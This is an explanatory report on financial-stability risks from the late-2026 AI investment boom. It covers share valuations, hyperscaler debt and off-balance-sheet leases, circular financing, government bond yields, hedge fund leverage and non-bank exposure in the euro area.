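The best evidence for the optimists is corporate earnings. FactSet reported that S&P 500 profits grew more than 45% in the second quarter and, in October, expected growth of more than 35% for the third. The investment gains inflate the second-quarter profit figure, but they cannot explain that quarter's revenue growth, which was the fastest since late 2021. The Magnificent Seven were not solely responsible either, since the other companies' profits grew faster in the third quarter.

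24/7 Wall St. reports that profit forecasts rose by 34% between the start of 2026 and 5 November, while share prices rose by 7%. That difference alone reduces the forward price-to-earnings ratio by about a fifth. Part of the 34% reflects the passage of time, since the twelve months ahead now lie mostly in 2027. Two weeks earlier, an analysis by Yardeni's firm put the increases at 31% and 13.3%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). The two sets of figures may differ slightly in method, but together they suggest that analysts were still raising their forecasts while investors were paying less for each dollar of forecast profit.

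This is the opposite of a typical bubble, in which prices run ahead of profits. *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) described 2026 as an "earnings-led bull market" and the political backlash against data centres as a "speed bump". Investors may be foolishly pessimistic, as Yardeni implies, or they may doubt forecasts that analysts still believe.

Some evidence supports the second view. Adrian argued in June that the boom did not resemble a bubble, partly because profits kept exceeding expectations. They still did in the third quarter, but by the smallest margin since late 2022, according to FactSet. Expectations have been catching up with results, which leaves less room for positive surprises. FactSet also counted hundreds of new legal barriers to data centre construction across the United States, and project delays postpone revenue.

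The ECB warned in its *Financial Stability Review* of November 2025 that the mood could change abruptly if technology companies' profits "fail to deliver on expectations". Technology shares fell in the autumn of 2026 even though profits met expectations, after the American midterm elections raised fears of limits on AI and data centres.

Progress in AI, such as the jump in hacking ability that Lagarde described in October, also supports the optimists' case. Faster progress makes large future revenues more believable, because customers will pay for work that earlier systems could not do. But it does not guarantee profits for shareholders. If several developers improve at a similar speed, they may have to pass most of the benefit on to customers, and a better model can make last year's expensive one obsolete.

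Today's leading companies also differ from many prominent dotcom companies, some of which had hardly any revenue. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet and was briefly the world's most valuable company, is a more relevant comparison. It was profitable in 2000 and its customers needed its products, but investors were paying more than 100 times its expected profits. Although Cisco later earned far more than it did in 2000, its shares did not regain that year's peak until December 2025. Large AI companies as a group trade at a much lower multiple of expected profits. In early November, the technology sector's ratio of share prices to expected profits was about a third of its level in 2000.

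Professional investors drew different conclusions from these facts. Morgan Stanley and UBS considered the November selling overdone, 樊 reports. Morgan Stanley expected restrictions to delay some data centre projects to 2028 or 2029 but not stop them. Citi still favoured technology shares in the long run but lowered its rating on them to neutral, and wanted to see clear pessimism among investors before recommending them again. It noted, however, that profit forecasts for 2027 had stayed stable while prices fell. The banks' optimism deserves some discount because they earn money when clients buy shares and take part in flotations. A central bank's pessimism might too, since its job includes watching for crashes.

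On this evidence, it is harder to argue in November 2026 than it was a year earlier that listed AI shares in general are wildly overpriced. The ECB's weaker claim, that prices depend on ambitious profit expectations, still holds. An investor who expects today's margins and growth to last has good reason to call the shares fairly priced or cheap, while one who expects profits to return to normal can point to CAPE and call them very expensive.

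### Why a high ratio cannot date a fall

Over a long period, the return on a share comes from dividends, growth in profits and any change in the ratio of its price to profits. That ratio cannot rise for ever, so a very high starting point makes a decline more likely than a further large increase. A high ratio also means that each euro invested buys less profit.

Suppose a market trades at 40 times profits and eventually returns to 20, while profits grow by 5% a year. If the change takes ten years, the falling ratio costs investors about 6.7% a year, and prices fall by roughly 2% a year after profit growth. If it takes twenty years, the cost is 3.4% a year and prices still rise slowly. If it happens in one year, prices nearly halve. The starting and final ratios are the same in each case, so an investor who knew both still could not predict whether prices would crash or change slowly over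 many years. The timing depends on a trigger, such as an election, a bad set of results or an increase in interest rates.

The dotcom peak fits the long-run pattern well, since people who bought American shares at the end of 1999 lost money after inflation over the following decade. More recent returns fit it less well. CAPE was already high at the end of 2020, yet American shares gained almost 49% after inflation from January 2021 to November 2025, according to the fund manager Dimensional. A century of data also contains only ten separate decades, which is a small sample for predicting the next one.

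The investment firm Fisher Investments illustrates the problem of timing with a speech by Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve. On 5 December 1996, he asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The S&P 500 more than doubled before it peaked in March 2000. It then lost about half its value, but at its low in October 2002 it was still slightly higher than on the day he spoke.

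## How does the debt behind AI investment spread the risk beyond the stock market?

Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with cash from their own businesses. If the investment had failed, their shareholders would have borne most of the loss. In 2026 most of these companies spent more than their businesses brought in and borrowed to cover the difference, so insurers, pension funds, banks and private lenders now depend on AI revenue as well.

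### The funding gap

Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital spending, which pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta still had a combined $209 billion of free cash flow in the year to September 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. But capital spending across a wider group of cloud and internet companies rose 65% in 2025 to more than $500 billion, according to MTN Consulting. That group's free cash flow margin was its lowest in 15 years, even though its profit margin was its highest over the same period.

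Those two records are compatible because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is expected to be used. A company that buys €50 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years pays at once but deducts only €10 billion a year from its profits. During a building boom, profits therefore look much stronger than cash flow.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that cash from operations at five hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) was growing by about 23% a year, while their capital spending was growing by about 70%. At those rates, a company that takes in €100 billion and spends €60 billion in the first year would have a surplus of €40 billion that year and €21 billion in the second, then a shortfall of €22 billion in the third. Epoch AI expected the group's combined free cash flow to reach zero around the third quarter of 2026. If the trends it identified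 continued, only Oracle and Amazon would have run short by then. Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027, and Microsoft in 2028.

The gap seems to have opened sooner. The ECB found that free cash flow turned negative for most hyperscalers in 2026, according to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026). Particle News reported that Microsoft alone projected about $190 billion of capital spending for the year.

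Borrowing has grown to match. The Fed counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the total for 2023, 樊 reports. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond sales by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. (Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

### Who lends, and against what?

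The money reaches data centres through several channels, and a single project often uses more than one of them.

| Channel | Who lends | What secures the loan | Who loses if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Insurers, pension funds, bond funds | Usually only the company's promise | Shareholders first, then bondholders |
| Private credit | Funds that lend directly to companies | The project or the borrower's assets | The project's owners, then the funds' investors |
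| Leases | Banks, bondholders and funds that lend to the landlord | The building and the promised rent | The tenant during the lease, then the landlord and its lenders |
| Special-purpose companies | Buyers of privately sold debt, and banks | The data centre, its lease and any guarantee | The owners, then the lenders, unless the tenant has guaranteed the value |
| Loans secured on chips | Private funds and banks | The chips and the income from renting them out | The borrower, then the lender, or the chip maker if it gave a guarantee |

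Corporate bonds are the simplest case. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (BIS, 2026) reports that hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of them in 2025, and Colliander puts the figure for the American market alone at over $200 billion in 2026. Investors were eager at first. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors ordered $125 billion worth and accepted a yield on the 40-year bonds only 1.1 percentage points above that of US government debt, according to IESE Insight.

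Meta owes that money whether or not its data centres make a profit. But bondholders can lose money even without a default. Suppose an investor pays €100 for a 30-year bond with yearly interest of €5.50. If lenders become slightly more worried and want a 6% return, the bond's price drops to about €93. An insurer that can wait 30 years will still get its €100 back, but a fund whose clients want their money next week may have to sell at the lower price.

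Leases are harder to follow. American data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Hyperscalers now ask for shorter leases with an option to renew, because AI equipment typically stays useful for only four to six years (Fortune, 2026). A short lease may leave the landlord with a building nobody wants, so tenants often guarantee part of the property's value.

Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet only when it can start using the property. The rating agency Moody's argued in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that companies' accounts may therefore make them look safer than they are. According to the bond-market publication IFR, Moody's calculated that five hyperscalers doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, with more than two-thirds of that not yet on their balance sheets.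 9fin reported that Microsoft's unrecorded lease commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year.

### Hyperion, a data centre that belongs to someone else

The financing of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana combines private credit, a lease and a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which took 80% of it. The special-purpose company, Beignet Investor, raised about $27 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity from Blue Owl, according to World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?*. The debt had an A+ rating and a yield of 6.58%.

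Meta rents the site from the joint venture. According to Meta's disclosures, tabulated in Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*, development costs are about $27 billion, but the initial lease commitment is only $12.3 billion. If Meta paid that rent and left, the lenders would still be owed a great deal. Meta therefore also guaranteed the site's value, with a threshold of about $28 billion. If Meta left when the site was worth $20 billion, it could have to pay up to the $8 billion difference.

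The guarantee leaves much of the risk with Meta, although the $27 billion is not among its debts. Lenders are relying more on Meta's financial strength than on the resale value of buildings in Louisiana. As Barclays analysts point out in the Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX*, someone who owns both Meta's bonds and the joint venture's debt has lent twice to much the same borrower.

The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing". According to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026), it also points out that banks provide funding lines to these special-purpose companies. If private lenders withdraw when a loan falls due, a bank may have to supply the money when nobody else will. The bank can then be exposed to a data centre even though it never chose to make a long-term loan to it.

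### Lending against chips

Smaller cloud companies and AI developers cannot borrow on their credit alone, as Meta can, so lenders take their chips as collateral. But chips lose value quickly, and even faster when a better chip comes out.

Suppose a company buys chips for €100 million with a €70 million loan, repayable in equal parts over five years. After two years it still owes €42 million. If the company fails at that point and the chips sell for €50 million, the lender recovers the full €42 million. If they sell for €25 million, the lender loses €17 million.

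Chip makers often guarantee what their chips will be worth to make such loans easier to get, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's report. If the chip maker in this example had guaranteed €40 million, it would pay €15 million and the lender would lose only €2 million. But used chips are likely to be cheap when demand for new ones is weak, so the chip maker would have to pay on its guarantees while its own sales were falling.

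### More than $4 trillion in commitments

In *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, Box 3 of the *Financial Stability Review* and the ECB's main study of these debts, Puga (2026) and five colleagues used company filings to add up obligations that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic had not recorded as debt. The total exceeded $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, well above the debts on the companies' balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. Puga and colleagues describe promised payments for other firms' data centres and chips as "debt-like in economic terms", because those firms borrow against the payments.

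The Fed reached a similar conclusion with a different method and sample. It counted $3 trillion in unrecorded leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the recorded debt of seven technology companies at a little over $800 billion. If these are the same seven, their unrecorded commitments were nearly four times their recorded debt.

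These totals are easy to misread. A 15-year rent commitment is counted as the sum of its future payments, while a bond is counted at the amount borrowed, so comparing the two exaggerates the commitments. The companies will also get computing power for the money, and would have bought some of it anyway. The ECB's sample includes both customers and their suppliers, so if an AI developer promises to rent computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to buy chips to provide it, the total may include the same demand twice.

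The commitments matter mainly because companies cannot easily cancel them. A hyperscaler that pays for data centres from its own cash can stop building when demand weakens, but one that has signed leases and contracts that require payment whether or not it takes delivery must keep paying. In the ECB's adverse scenario, profits are lower than expected, more of these obligations gradually appear on balance sheets, and credit ratings fall.

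Puga and her colleagues compare the rapid shift to debt with both the dotcom boom and the American subprime mortgage boom, which ended in the 2008 crisis. Lichtenberg illustrates the subprime comparison with Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets it had kept in separate vehicles. The accounting is similar, but vehicles like Citigroup's owned long-term assets and relied heavily on short-term borrowing, so they were in trouble as soon as lenders refused to renew their loans. Most hyperscaler bonds run for more than five years, as BIS notes, and the lenders cannot demand early repayment.

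Slok (2026) makes this case most fully in a paper for the ECB's Sintra forum. He argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are patient lenders, and that a data centre with a 20-year life is more safely financed by a pension fund than by bank deposits that savers can withdraw overnight. Slok works for Apollo, a large private-credit lender, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he is right that patient lenders make a sudden run less likely.

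The loans can still go bad because the debt can outlast the chips, as Adrian and the ECB have both warned. A company that repays a 20-year loan in equal parts still owes three-quarters of it after five years, when it may need to borrow again for new chips. With patient lenders, losses would probably emerge over years rather than in a week. That would be much less dangerous for the financial system, but the pension fund would still lose money.

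### Circular financing

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's reported sales rise by $10 billion, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker reports $6 billion of profit. It also records its stake in the developer at $10 billion.

If the developer then fails, the chip maker writes off the stake. Its total loss is $4 billion, the cost of making chips that it in effect gave away. A large company can survive that. The greater danger is that investors expected the $6 billion profit to recur every year. If they valued the chip maker at 25 times profits, they would have added $150 billion to the value of its shares, and other firms may have borrowed to build factories and power lines for demand that didn't exist.

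In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia chips. Part of the investors' money could return to them as revenue. But their investments total at most $15 billion, so at least half of the $30 billion has to come from elsewhere, such as Anthropic's customers or other investors. Nvidia also owns stakes in OpenAI and in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Puga and her colleagues object that such deals "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider".

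Defenders usually call this ordinary vendor finance. Car makers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier often knows the customer's business better than a bank does, and the arrangement is harmless if the customer earns enough from outsiders to repay. Vendor finance went badly for telephone equipment makers around 2000 because many of the young network companies they lent to never found enough customers.

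Outside revenue is therefore the test, and there is a lot of it. In the spring of 2026 Google's cloud business reported quarterly revenue of about $20 billion, up 63% in a year, and Microsoft said its AI business was bringing in about $37 billion a year, according to Particle News. Google also had about $462 billion of unfilled orders. Those orders are weaker evidence than the revenue, since some probably come from AI developers that will need to raise more money before they can pay.

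### American technology debt in euros

Hyperscalers have also borrowed heavily from European investors. Amazon's €14.5 billion bond sale in March 2026 set a record for the euro corporate bond market, according to Invezz's *Big Tech taps global bond markets as AI infrastructure costs surge* (2026). By August the hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding, according to *Big tech, big debt* by ECB economists Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026).

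That was only slightly more than 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices. But the companies borrow for unusually long periods, and by November their bonds made up nearly 8% of investment-grade euro corporate bonds with more than ten years to run, Colliander reports. Such bonds are bought mostly by insurers and pension funds, which need assets that last as long as their commitments to customers.

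Duquerroy and her colleagues looked for side effects by comparing the credit spreads of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft with those of other companies in a Bloomberg index of euro corporate bonds. A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a low-risk rate. In market data up to 20 August, the three companies' spreads had risen with news of more spending and more bond sales, while other companies' spreads had stayed stable. The comparison is imperfect because the hyperscalers' bonds have longer maturities, and such bonds usually pay more. By November, however, their spreads had widened even relative to those of companies with the same credit rating, according to Colliander. The ECB takes this as a possible sign that investors find the ratings too generous.

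The economists found little harm to European borrowers from the hyperscalers' bond sales. Demand for these borrowers' bonds had remained strong, although some had reportedly avoided selling on the same days as the hyperscalers. Still, hyperscaler bonds made up 15% of the growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026, a large share for so few companies.

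*Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz and colleagues, 2026), Box 4 of the Review, finds that the hyperscalers' growing weight in that market has tied euro credit spreads more closely to American share returns, so European corporate bonds now offer less protection against a fall on Wall Street. Early evidence suggests that insurers and pension funds hold modestly more hyperscaler debt than the companies' share of the market would imply. In time, these larger holdings could leave less money for other borrowers.

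Christine Lagarde took a calmer view in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. Lagarde (2026) wrote that hyperscalers' bond sales had so far had only small, temporary effects on similar companies' borrowing and no significant effect on government bond yields. She added that euro area exposure to AI debt "remains low for now", so a shock would probably reach Europe mainly through falling share prices and contagion between markets. But she expected AI borrowing to increase substantially and spread beyond the hyperscalers. The debt described in the two boxes is therefore more a growing weakness for Europe than a present one.

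### From share prices to borrowing costs and back

A fall in share prices can raise a company's cost of debt even if its business has not changed, because lenders treat the market value of its shares as a rough measure of their cushion against losses. Selling new shares also raises less money after a fall, which leaves the company more dependent on loans. The effect varies greatly with the size of a company's debt relative to the value of its shares. If a company has €10 billion of debt and shares worth €100 billion, halving the share price still leaves a cushion five times the debt. If it has €15 billion of debt and shares worth €20 billion, the same fall makes the cushion smaller than the debt.

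Higher borrowing costs then reduce investment. For example, a $10 billion data centre paid for entirely with debt might earn $700 million a year after running costs and wear. At 6% interest, the owner pays $600 million a year and keeps $100 million. At 7.5%, the interest is $750 million, so the project loses money and a sensible company does not build it. If $6 billion of the budget was for chips and other equipment, the suppliers lose those sales. Analysts then cut their profit forecasts, the suppliers' shares fall, and lenders become more cautious about the next project.

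The largest companies have so far kept borrowing despite the higher spreads because their finances are generally strong. Moody's gave Microsoft its highest possible rating in February 2026, and rated Alphabet, Meta and Amazon not far below. But it rated Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, only two steps above junk, with a negative outlook. All five were increasingly profitable, according to Epoch AI. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), published in January, the BIS judged that the risks to financial stability appeared moderate, but added that share prices had risen far more than debt markets implied they should.

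The strongest companies could also restore much of their free cash flow by building less, although their existing commitments limit how quickly they can do so. A hyperscaler that halves its spending can probably still repay its debts, but the chip maker loses orders, the data centre developer loses a tenant, and the small cloud company may be unable to refinance the loan on its chips. The weakest borrowers are therefore likely to default first, and lenders' losses would depend on how much they had lent outside the largest companies.

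The biggest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance by the Fed's count, EconoTimes reports. The figure covers technology giants and electricity companies as well as data centre developers, special-purpose companies and private-credit vehicles, so much of the exposure is probably safe. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said on 16 November that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to tell who would bear the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

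## Why are bond markets on the same list?

Hyperscalers sell bonds to many of the same insurers, pension funds and asset managers that lend to governments. In the autumn of 2026, those investors demanded higher interest rates from governments than they had in many years. A bond's yield is the yearly return to an investor who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it. On 27 November, ten-year government bonds yielded 4.92% in the United States, 5.20% in the United Kingdom and 3.28% in Germany, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

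Government bond yields had risen in bursts. In mid-August, long-term borrowing costs in the United States, Germany and Japan reached their highest levels in decades, according to Reuters' *Bond markets from U.S. to Japan whacked* (2026). The 30-year American yield passed 5.3%, its highest since 2007, and the US Treasury announced that it would buy back more of its own debt. The announcement lowered long-term yields, as the World Economic Forum's *Bond sell-off* (2026) explains, but five weeks later the 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2004, according to Reuters' *Global bond selloff deepens* (2026). In early October, French ten-year yields reached a 24-year high.

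### Inflation, interest rates and public debt

Most bonds pay fixed sums, and inflation reduces what those sums will buy, so investors who expect more inflation want a higher yield. They also want a higher yield on a ten-year bond if they expect central banks to raise short-term interest rates, because they could instead make a series of short loans over the same ten years. *Global bond yields hit highest levels in decades* (Chivers, 2026) describes both causes. Renewed conflict in the Gulf had pushed up oil prices, and the Fed's chairman had hinted at higher rates. By late November investors expected the Fed and the ECB to raise rates in December.

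Public debt is the third cause. A government with a large deficit has to sell more bonds and may need to offer higher interest to find buyers. In the foreword to its Review, the ECB calls fiscal consolidation, meaning smaller deficits, "overdue".

Nobody can say precisely how much each cause contributed. On 18 August, Reuters put renewed inflation worries first. A day later, *Global bond markets put governments on notice over fiscal, inflation risks* (2026), a Reuters report in Gulf Times, stressed government debt and geopolitics. The two-year American yield depends mainly on what investors expect the Fed to do. In late November it was 4.69%, less than a quarter of a percentage point below the ten-year yield. Expected Fed policy may therefore explain most of the level of American yields, unless investors thought the Fed would later cut rates again.

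Debt was more clearly the issue in France. *L'allarme della Bce* (Ripoli, 2026) reports the ECB's finding that the gap between French and German ten-year yields had widened significantly because investors were increasingly worried about political risk before the 2027 elections. Some other heavily indebted governments' bonds also suffered, while German bonds benefited from their reputation as a safe haven. Prices swung and trading became difficult for short periods, but the ECB still considered markets orderly.

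Some arithmetic shows why higher yields worry finance ministers. To keep its debt stable relative to the economy, a government needs a budget surplus before interest payments of roughly:

surplus = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt

Suppose a government's debt equals 100% of yearly national income, and both the interest rate and growth (including inflation) are 3%. The government can keep the debt at 100% of income by balancing its budget before interest. If the interest rate rises to 4%, it needs a surplus before interest of 1% of national income every year. If inflation caused the higher rate, growth will probably rise too, and the surplus needed will be much smaller.

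The cost also arrives slowly, since existing bonds keep their original interest rates. If an eighth of the debt falls due each year, a one-point increase in yields adds about 0.125% of national income to the interest bill in the first year, or 0.25% if a quarter falls due. Ripoli reports the ECB's concern that larger borrowing needs and a changing set of investors are making shorter bonds more attractive to governments. Shorter bonds may be easier to sell, but governments must replace them sooner, at whatever rate investors want by then.

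### Why prices fall when yields rise

Suppose a government sold a ten-year bond for €100 that pays €4 a year. If yields rise to 5%, new bonds at the same price pay €5, so nobody will give €100 for the old one. Its owner will receive €1 less each year for ten years. At a 5% yield, those ten missing euros are worth less than €10 today:

1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05¹⁰ = €7.72

The old bond's price therefore falls to about €92.30, a loss of almost 8%. If the bond had 30 years left, the owner would miss out on €1 a year for that whole time, and the loss would be about 15%. With two years left, the loss would be less than 2%.

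An owner who can hold the bond until it matures still gets the full €100, so the loss is most dangerous for investors who have borrowed and may have to sell early.

### Hedge funds that borrow to buy bonds

Hedge funds usually borrow against government bonds through repurchase agreements, or repos. The fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is really a loan, with the price difference as interest, and the lender keeps the bond if the fund fails to pay.

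A fund might hold €100 million of ten-year bonds, financed with €5 million of its own capital and €95 million of repo loans. If yields rise from 4% to 4.25%, the bonds lose about 2% of their value, leaving the fund with €98 million of bonds and €3 million of capital. To return to its original leverage of twenty times capital, it can hold only €60 million of bonds, so the €2 million loss forces it to sell €38 million.

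The general rule is simple:

forced sales = (leverage − 1) × loss

Here leverage means assets divided by capital. To return to leverage of exactly 20 after a loss, a fund must sell €19 of assets for each euro lost. A fund that keeps spare cash can sell less, and one whose managers panic may sell everything.

Hedgeweek's *ECB flags hedge fund leverage as potential threat* reports that the ECB's May 2026 Review put leverage in the basis trade, a common strategy, at roughly 25 times capital. In this trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. The fund is betting that a small gap between the two prices will close. If all bond prices fall, the gain on the contract roughly cancels the loss on the bond, so the example above overstates the danger that rising yields pose to these funds.

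The fund gets into trouble if the gap widens or its lenders become nervous. Suppose a lender lends €96 against every €100 of bonds, so that €4 million of capital supports €100 million of bonds. If the lender then offers only €92, the same capital supports €50 million, and the fund has to sell half its bonds even though it has lost nothing.

Hedge funds now account for more than half of trading in Europe's roughly $13 trillion government bond market, up from 30% in 2020, according to ECB estimates in Hedgeweek's *European bond market turmoil places hedge funds under scrutiny*. This means other investors increasingly rely on hedge funds when they want to buy or sell. Central banks, pension funds and banks have all stepped back from the market. Hedge funds' share of trading can be much larger than their share of holdings, because a fund that buys and sells the same bond ten times in a week adds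 a lot to trading and little to holdings.

Box 7 of the ECB's November Review, *The footprint of hedge funds in euro area sovereign bond markets* (2026), examines hedge funds' role through the repo market. The Review says hedge funds absorb new government debt and make bonds easier to trade, but warns that their rapid exit could raise yields sharply without much change in a country's economy or finances. Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility* reports that Vujčić said five large firms account for a substantial share of the trading. If one of them had to sell, few others would be big enough to take its place.

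Banks are exposed to the same trades. The ECB found in 2024 that five euro area banks accounted for 64% of repo borrowing from hedge funds.

### Did hedge funds make the French sell-off worse?

In early October, the gap between French and German yields grew more in two days than at any time since the euro area debt crisis. Lauréline Renaud-Chatelain, a strategist at Pictet Wealth Management, thought hedge funds might explain why the move was so severe without a real catalyst. Mannix (2026), in *How hedge funds ‘hooked’ on carry fuelled rates mayhem in Europe*, suspects traders who were betting on calm markets. They earn a steady income while prices barely move but lose heavily when prices move sharply, so many may try to close their positions at once.

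The hedge funds' trade association objected that the evidence was anecdotal, which is fair even though the association has an obvious interest in saying so. French public debt, inflation and politics gave even investors without leverage good reasons to sell. Short-term funding markets also remained largely stable, according to Hedgeweek's *French repo market remains stable despite hedge fund bond sell-off*. If lenders had been cutting off hedge funds on a large scale, the strain would probably have appeared in those markets first. Some investors, including the insurer Standard Life, bought French bonds while they were cheap, and by mid-November the gap with Germany had narrowed somewhat.

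The October fall therefore supports a modest version of the ECB's warning. Hedge funds may well have sped it up, but nobody has published a measurement of their effect, and the spiral of forced sales and failing loans did not happen.

A finding about German bonds suggests why the next exit could still be abrupt. *Elastic cash inelastic repo* (Knab, 2026) describes research showing that when repo costs rise by 10%, hedge funds cut their borrowing by only 1%. If funds do not scale back gradually as borrowing gets more expensive, they may keep borrowing until losses or lenders force them to stop.

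### The British gilt crisis of 2022

British government bonds, known as gilts, went through the full spiral in September 2022. On 23 September, Liz Truss's new government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Within days, the 30-year gilt yield rose by more than a percentage point.

The forced sellers were pension schemes, which most people consider among the most patient investors. Many had invested in liability-driven investment funds, which borrow to hold long-dated gilts so that the schemes' assets move in line with the pensions they owe. These funds had far less leverage than a basis trade but held much longer-dated bonds. A fund with £25 million of capital and £75 million of loans would lose £15 million if its 30-year gilts fell by 15%. By the rule above, it would have to sell £45 million of gilts to bring its holdings back to four times its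 capital.

Higher yields had improved many pension schemes' finances, because they reduced the present value of pensions due decades later. But the funds needed cash within hours or days, and some schemes took longer to provide it. The funds sold gilts instead, which lowered prices and led to more demands for cash.

On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts. The 30-year yield dropped by about a percentage point that day, and the Bank eventually bought only £19.3 billion. Its researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced sales. The episode is the best evidence that leverage can turn a justified fall in bond prices into a much larger one, though the trigger was a government's budget rather than technology shares.

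### How bonds and AI shares affect each other

Higher government bond yields push share prices down by raising the return investors require from shares. The direction of this effect is well established, but its size varies, since growing profits or greater confidence can outweigh it.

The idea that AI companies compete with governments for lenders is mostly conjecture, at least in Europe. The hyperscalers' euro bonds total about €40 billion, well under 1% of the European government bond market. In November, Lagarde found no significant effect on government yields, as one would expect from such a small share. Competition could become noticeable first in very long bonds, where the hyperscalers borrow most heavily and there are few regular buyers.

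A jump in bond yields is likely to hurt AI shares, but a collapse in AI shares might help government bonds. If AI companies stopped building data centres, the inflation that many Fed officials attribute to the construction would ease, the companies would borrow less, and the Fed would have more reason to cut rates. All of this would push yields down and bond prices up. Whether AI shares and government bonds fall together therefore depends a good deal on which moves first.

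### When bonds stop cushioning losses

Many savers hold a portfolio such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. If shares fall by 20% and bonds gain 5%, the portfolio loses 10%. If bonds fall by 8% instead, it loses about 15%.

Bonds sometimes rise when shares fall, and sometimes fall with them. In 2008 American shares lost 37%, while US government bonds gained more than 10% because the Fed cut rates and frightened investors wanted safety. In 2022 the Fed raised rates in response to inflation, and American shares lost about 18% while a broad index of American bonds lost about 13%. Investors usually buy bonds when they fear a recession, but fear of inflation gives them reason to sell both bonds and shares. In the autumn of 2026 energy prices and interest rates were both rising, which looked more like 2022 than 2008.

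A change in how shares and bonds move together can also cause sales directly. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to +1 (always together). Suppose shares typically move by 16% in a year and bonds by 8%. A portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds then typically moves by 8.8% at a correlation of −0.4, and by 11.3% at +0.4. If the correlation rose from −0.4 to +0.4, a fund whose rules limit it to the lower figure would have to sell more than a fifth of its holdings, including bonds.

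The autumn sell-off gives only weak evidence of a joint fall in shares and bonds. The ten-year US Treasury yield rose from about 4.7% in mid-August to 4.92% in late November, so Treasury bonds did not offset losses on AI shares over those months. But a rise of that size lowers a ten-year bond's price by less than 2%, and three months of interest covers most of that loss. Yields on two dates also don't show how bonds moved on the days when shares fell fastest.

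A fall in AI shares might not hurt government bonds at all. Investors selling the shares could buy government bonds instead, pushing yields down as the damage spread, as happened in 2008. But government bonds can temporarily stop being a safe haven. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed economies, funds and other investors needed cash so urgently that they sold even US government bonds. The ten-year yield rose from about 0.5% to 1.2% in nine days, while shares were still falling, and the Fed had to buy enormous quantities of bonds to stop the rise.

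Banca d'Italia's *Rapporto sulla stabilità finanziaria* (2026) also lists the rise in long-term interest rates, along with high valuations, among the main sources of vulnerability worldwide. Within the euro area, the risk to government bonds differs by country. A crash that slowed the economy would reduce tax revenue everywhere, and governments that already have trouble convincing lenders would suffer most. In October investors preferred German bonds and sold French ones, and they might well do the same after a fall in AI shares.

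## How could investment funds and other non-banks make losses worse?

The hedge funds and British pension schemes that sold bonds in a hurry had used borrowed money. An ordinary investment fund can be forced to sell even if it hasn't borrowed, because its investors may ask for their money back at short notice. Insurers and pension funds rarely face such demands, but some of their contracts require them to find cash within a day.

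The ECB's November Review finds that the non-bank sector "remains vulnerable to rising risks from correlated valuation losses", for example if AI shares, corporate bonds and government bonds fall together.

### Who owns the AI shares and bonds

Non-banks hold around half of the world's financial assets, according to *Minding the Tails*, a speech by Madouros (2026), a deputy governor of the Central Bank of Ireland. The table gives approximate sizes for the three largest groups of non-banks in the euro area.

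| Institution | Assets, end of 2024 | Main links to AI | What could force it to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | about €18 trillion | American shares, corporate bonds | Withdrawals by investors |
| Insurers | about €9 trillion | Long-dated corporate bonds, shares held for customers | Cancelled policies, cash calls on derivatives |
| Pension funds | about €3.5 trillion | Shares held through funds, long-dated corporate bonds | Cash calls on derivatives |

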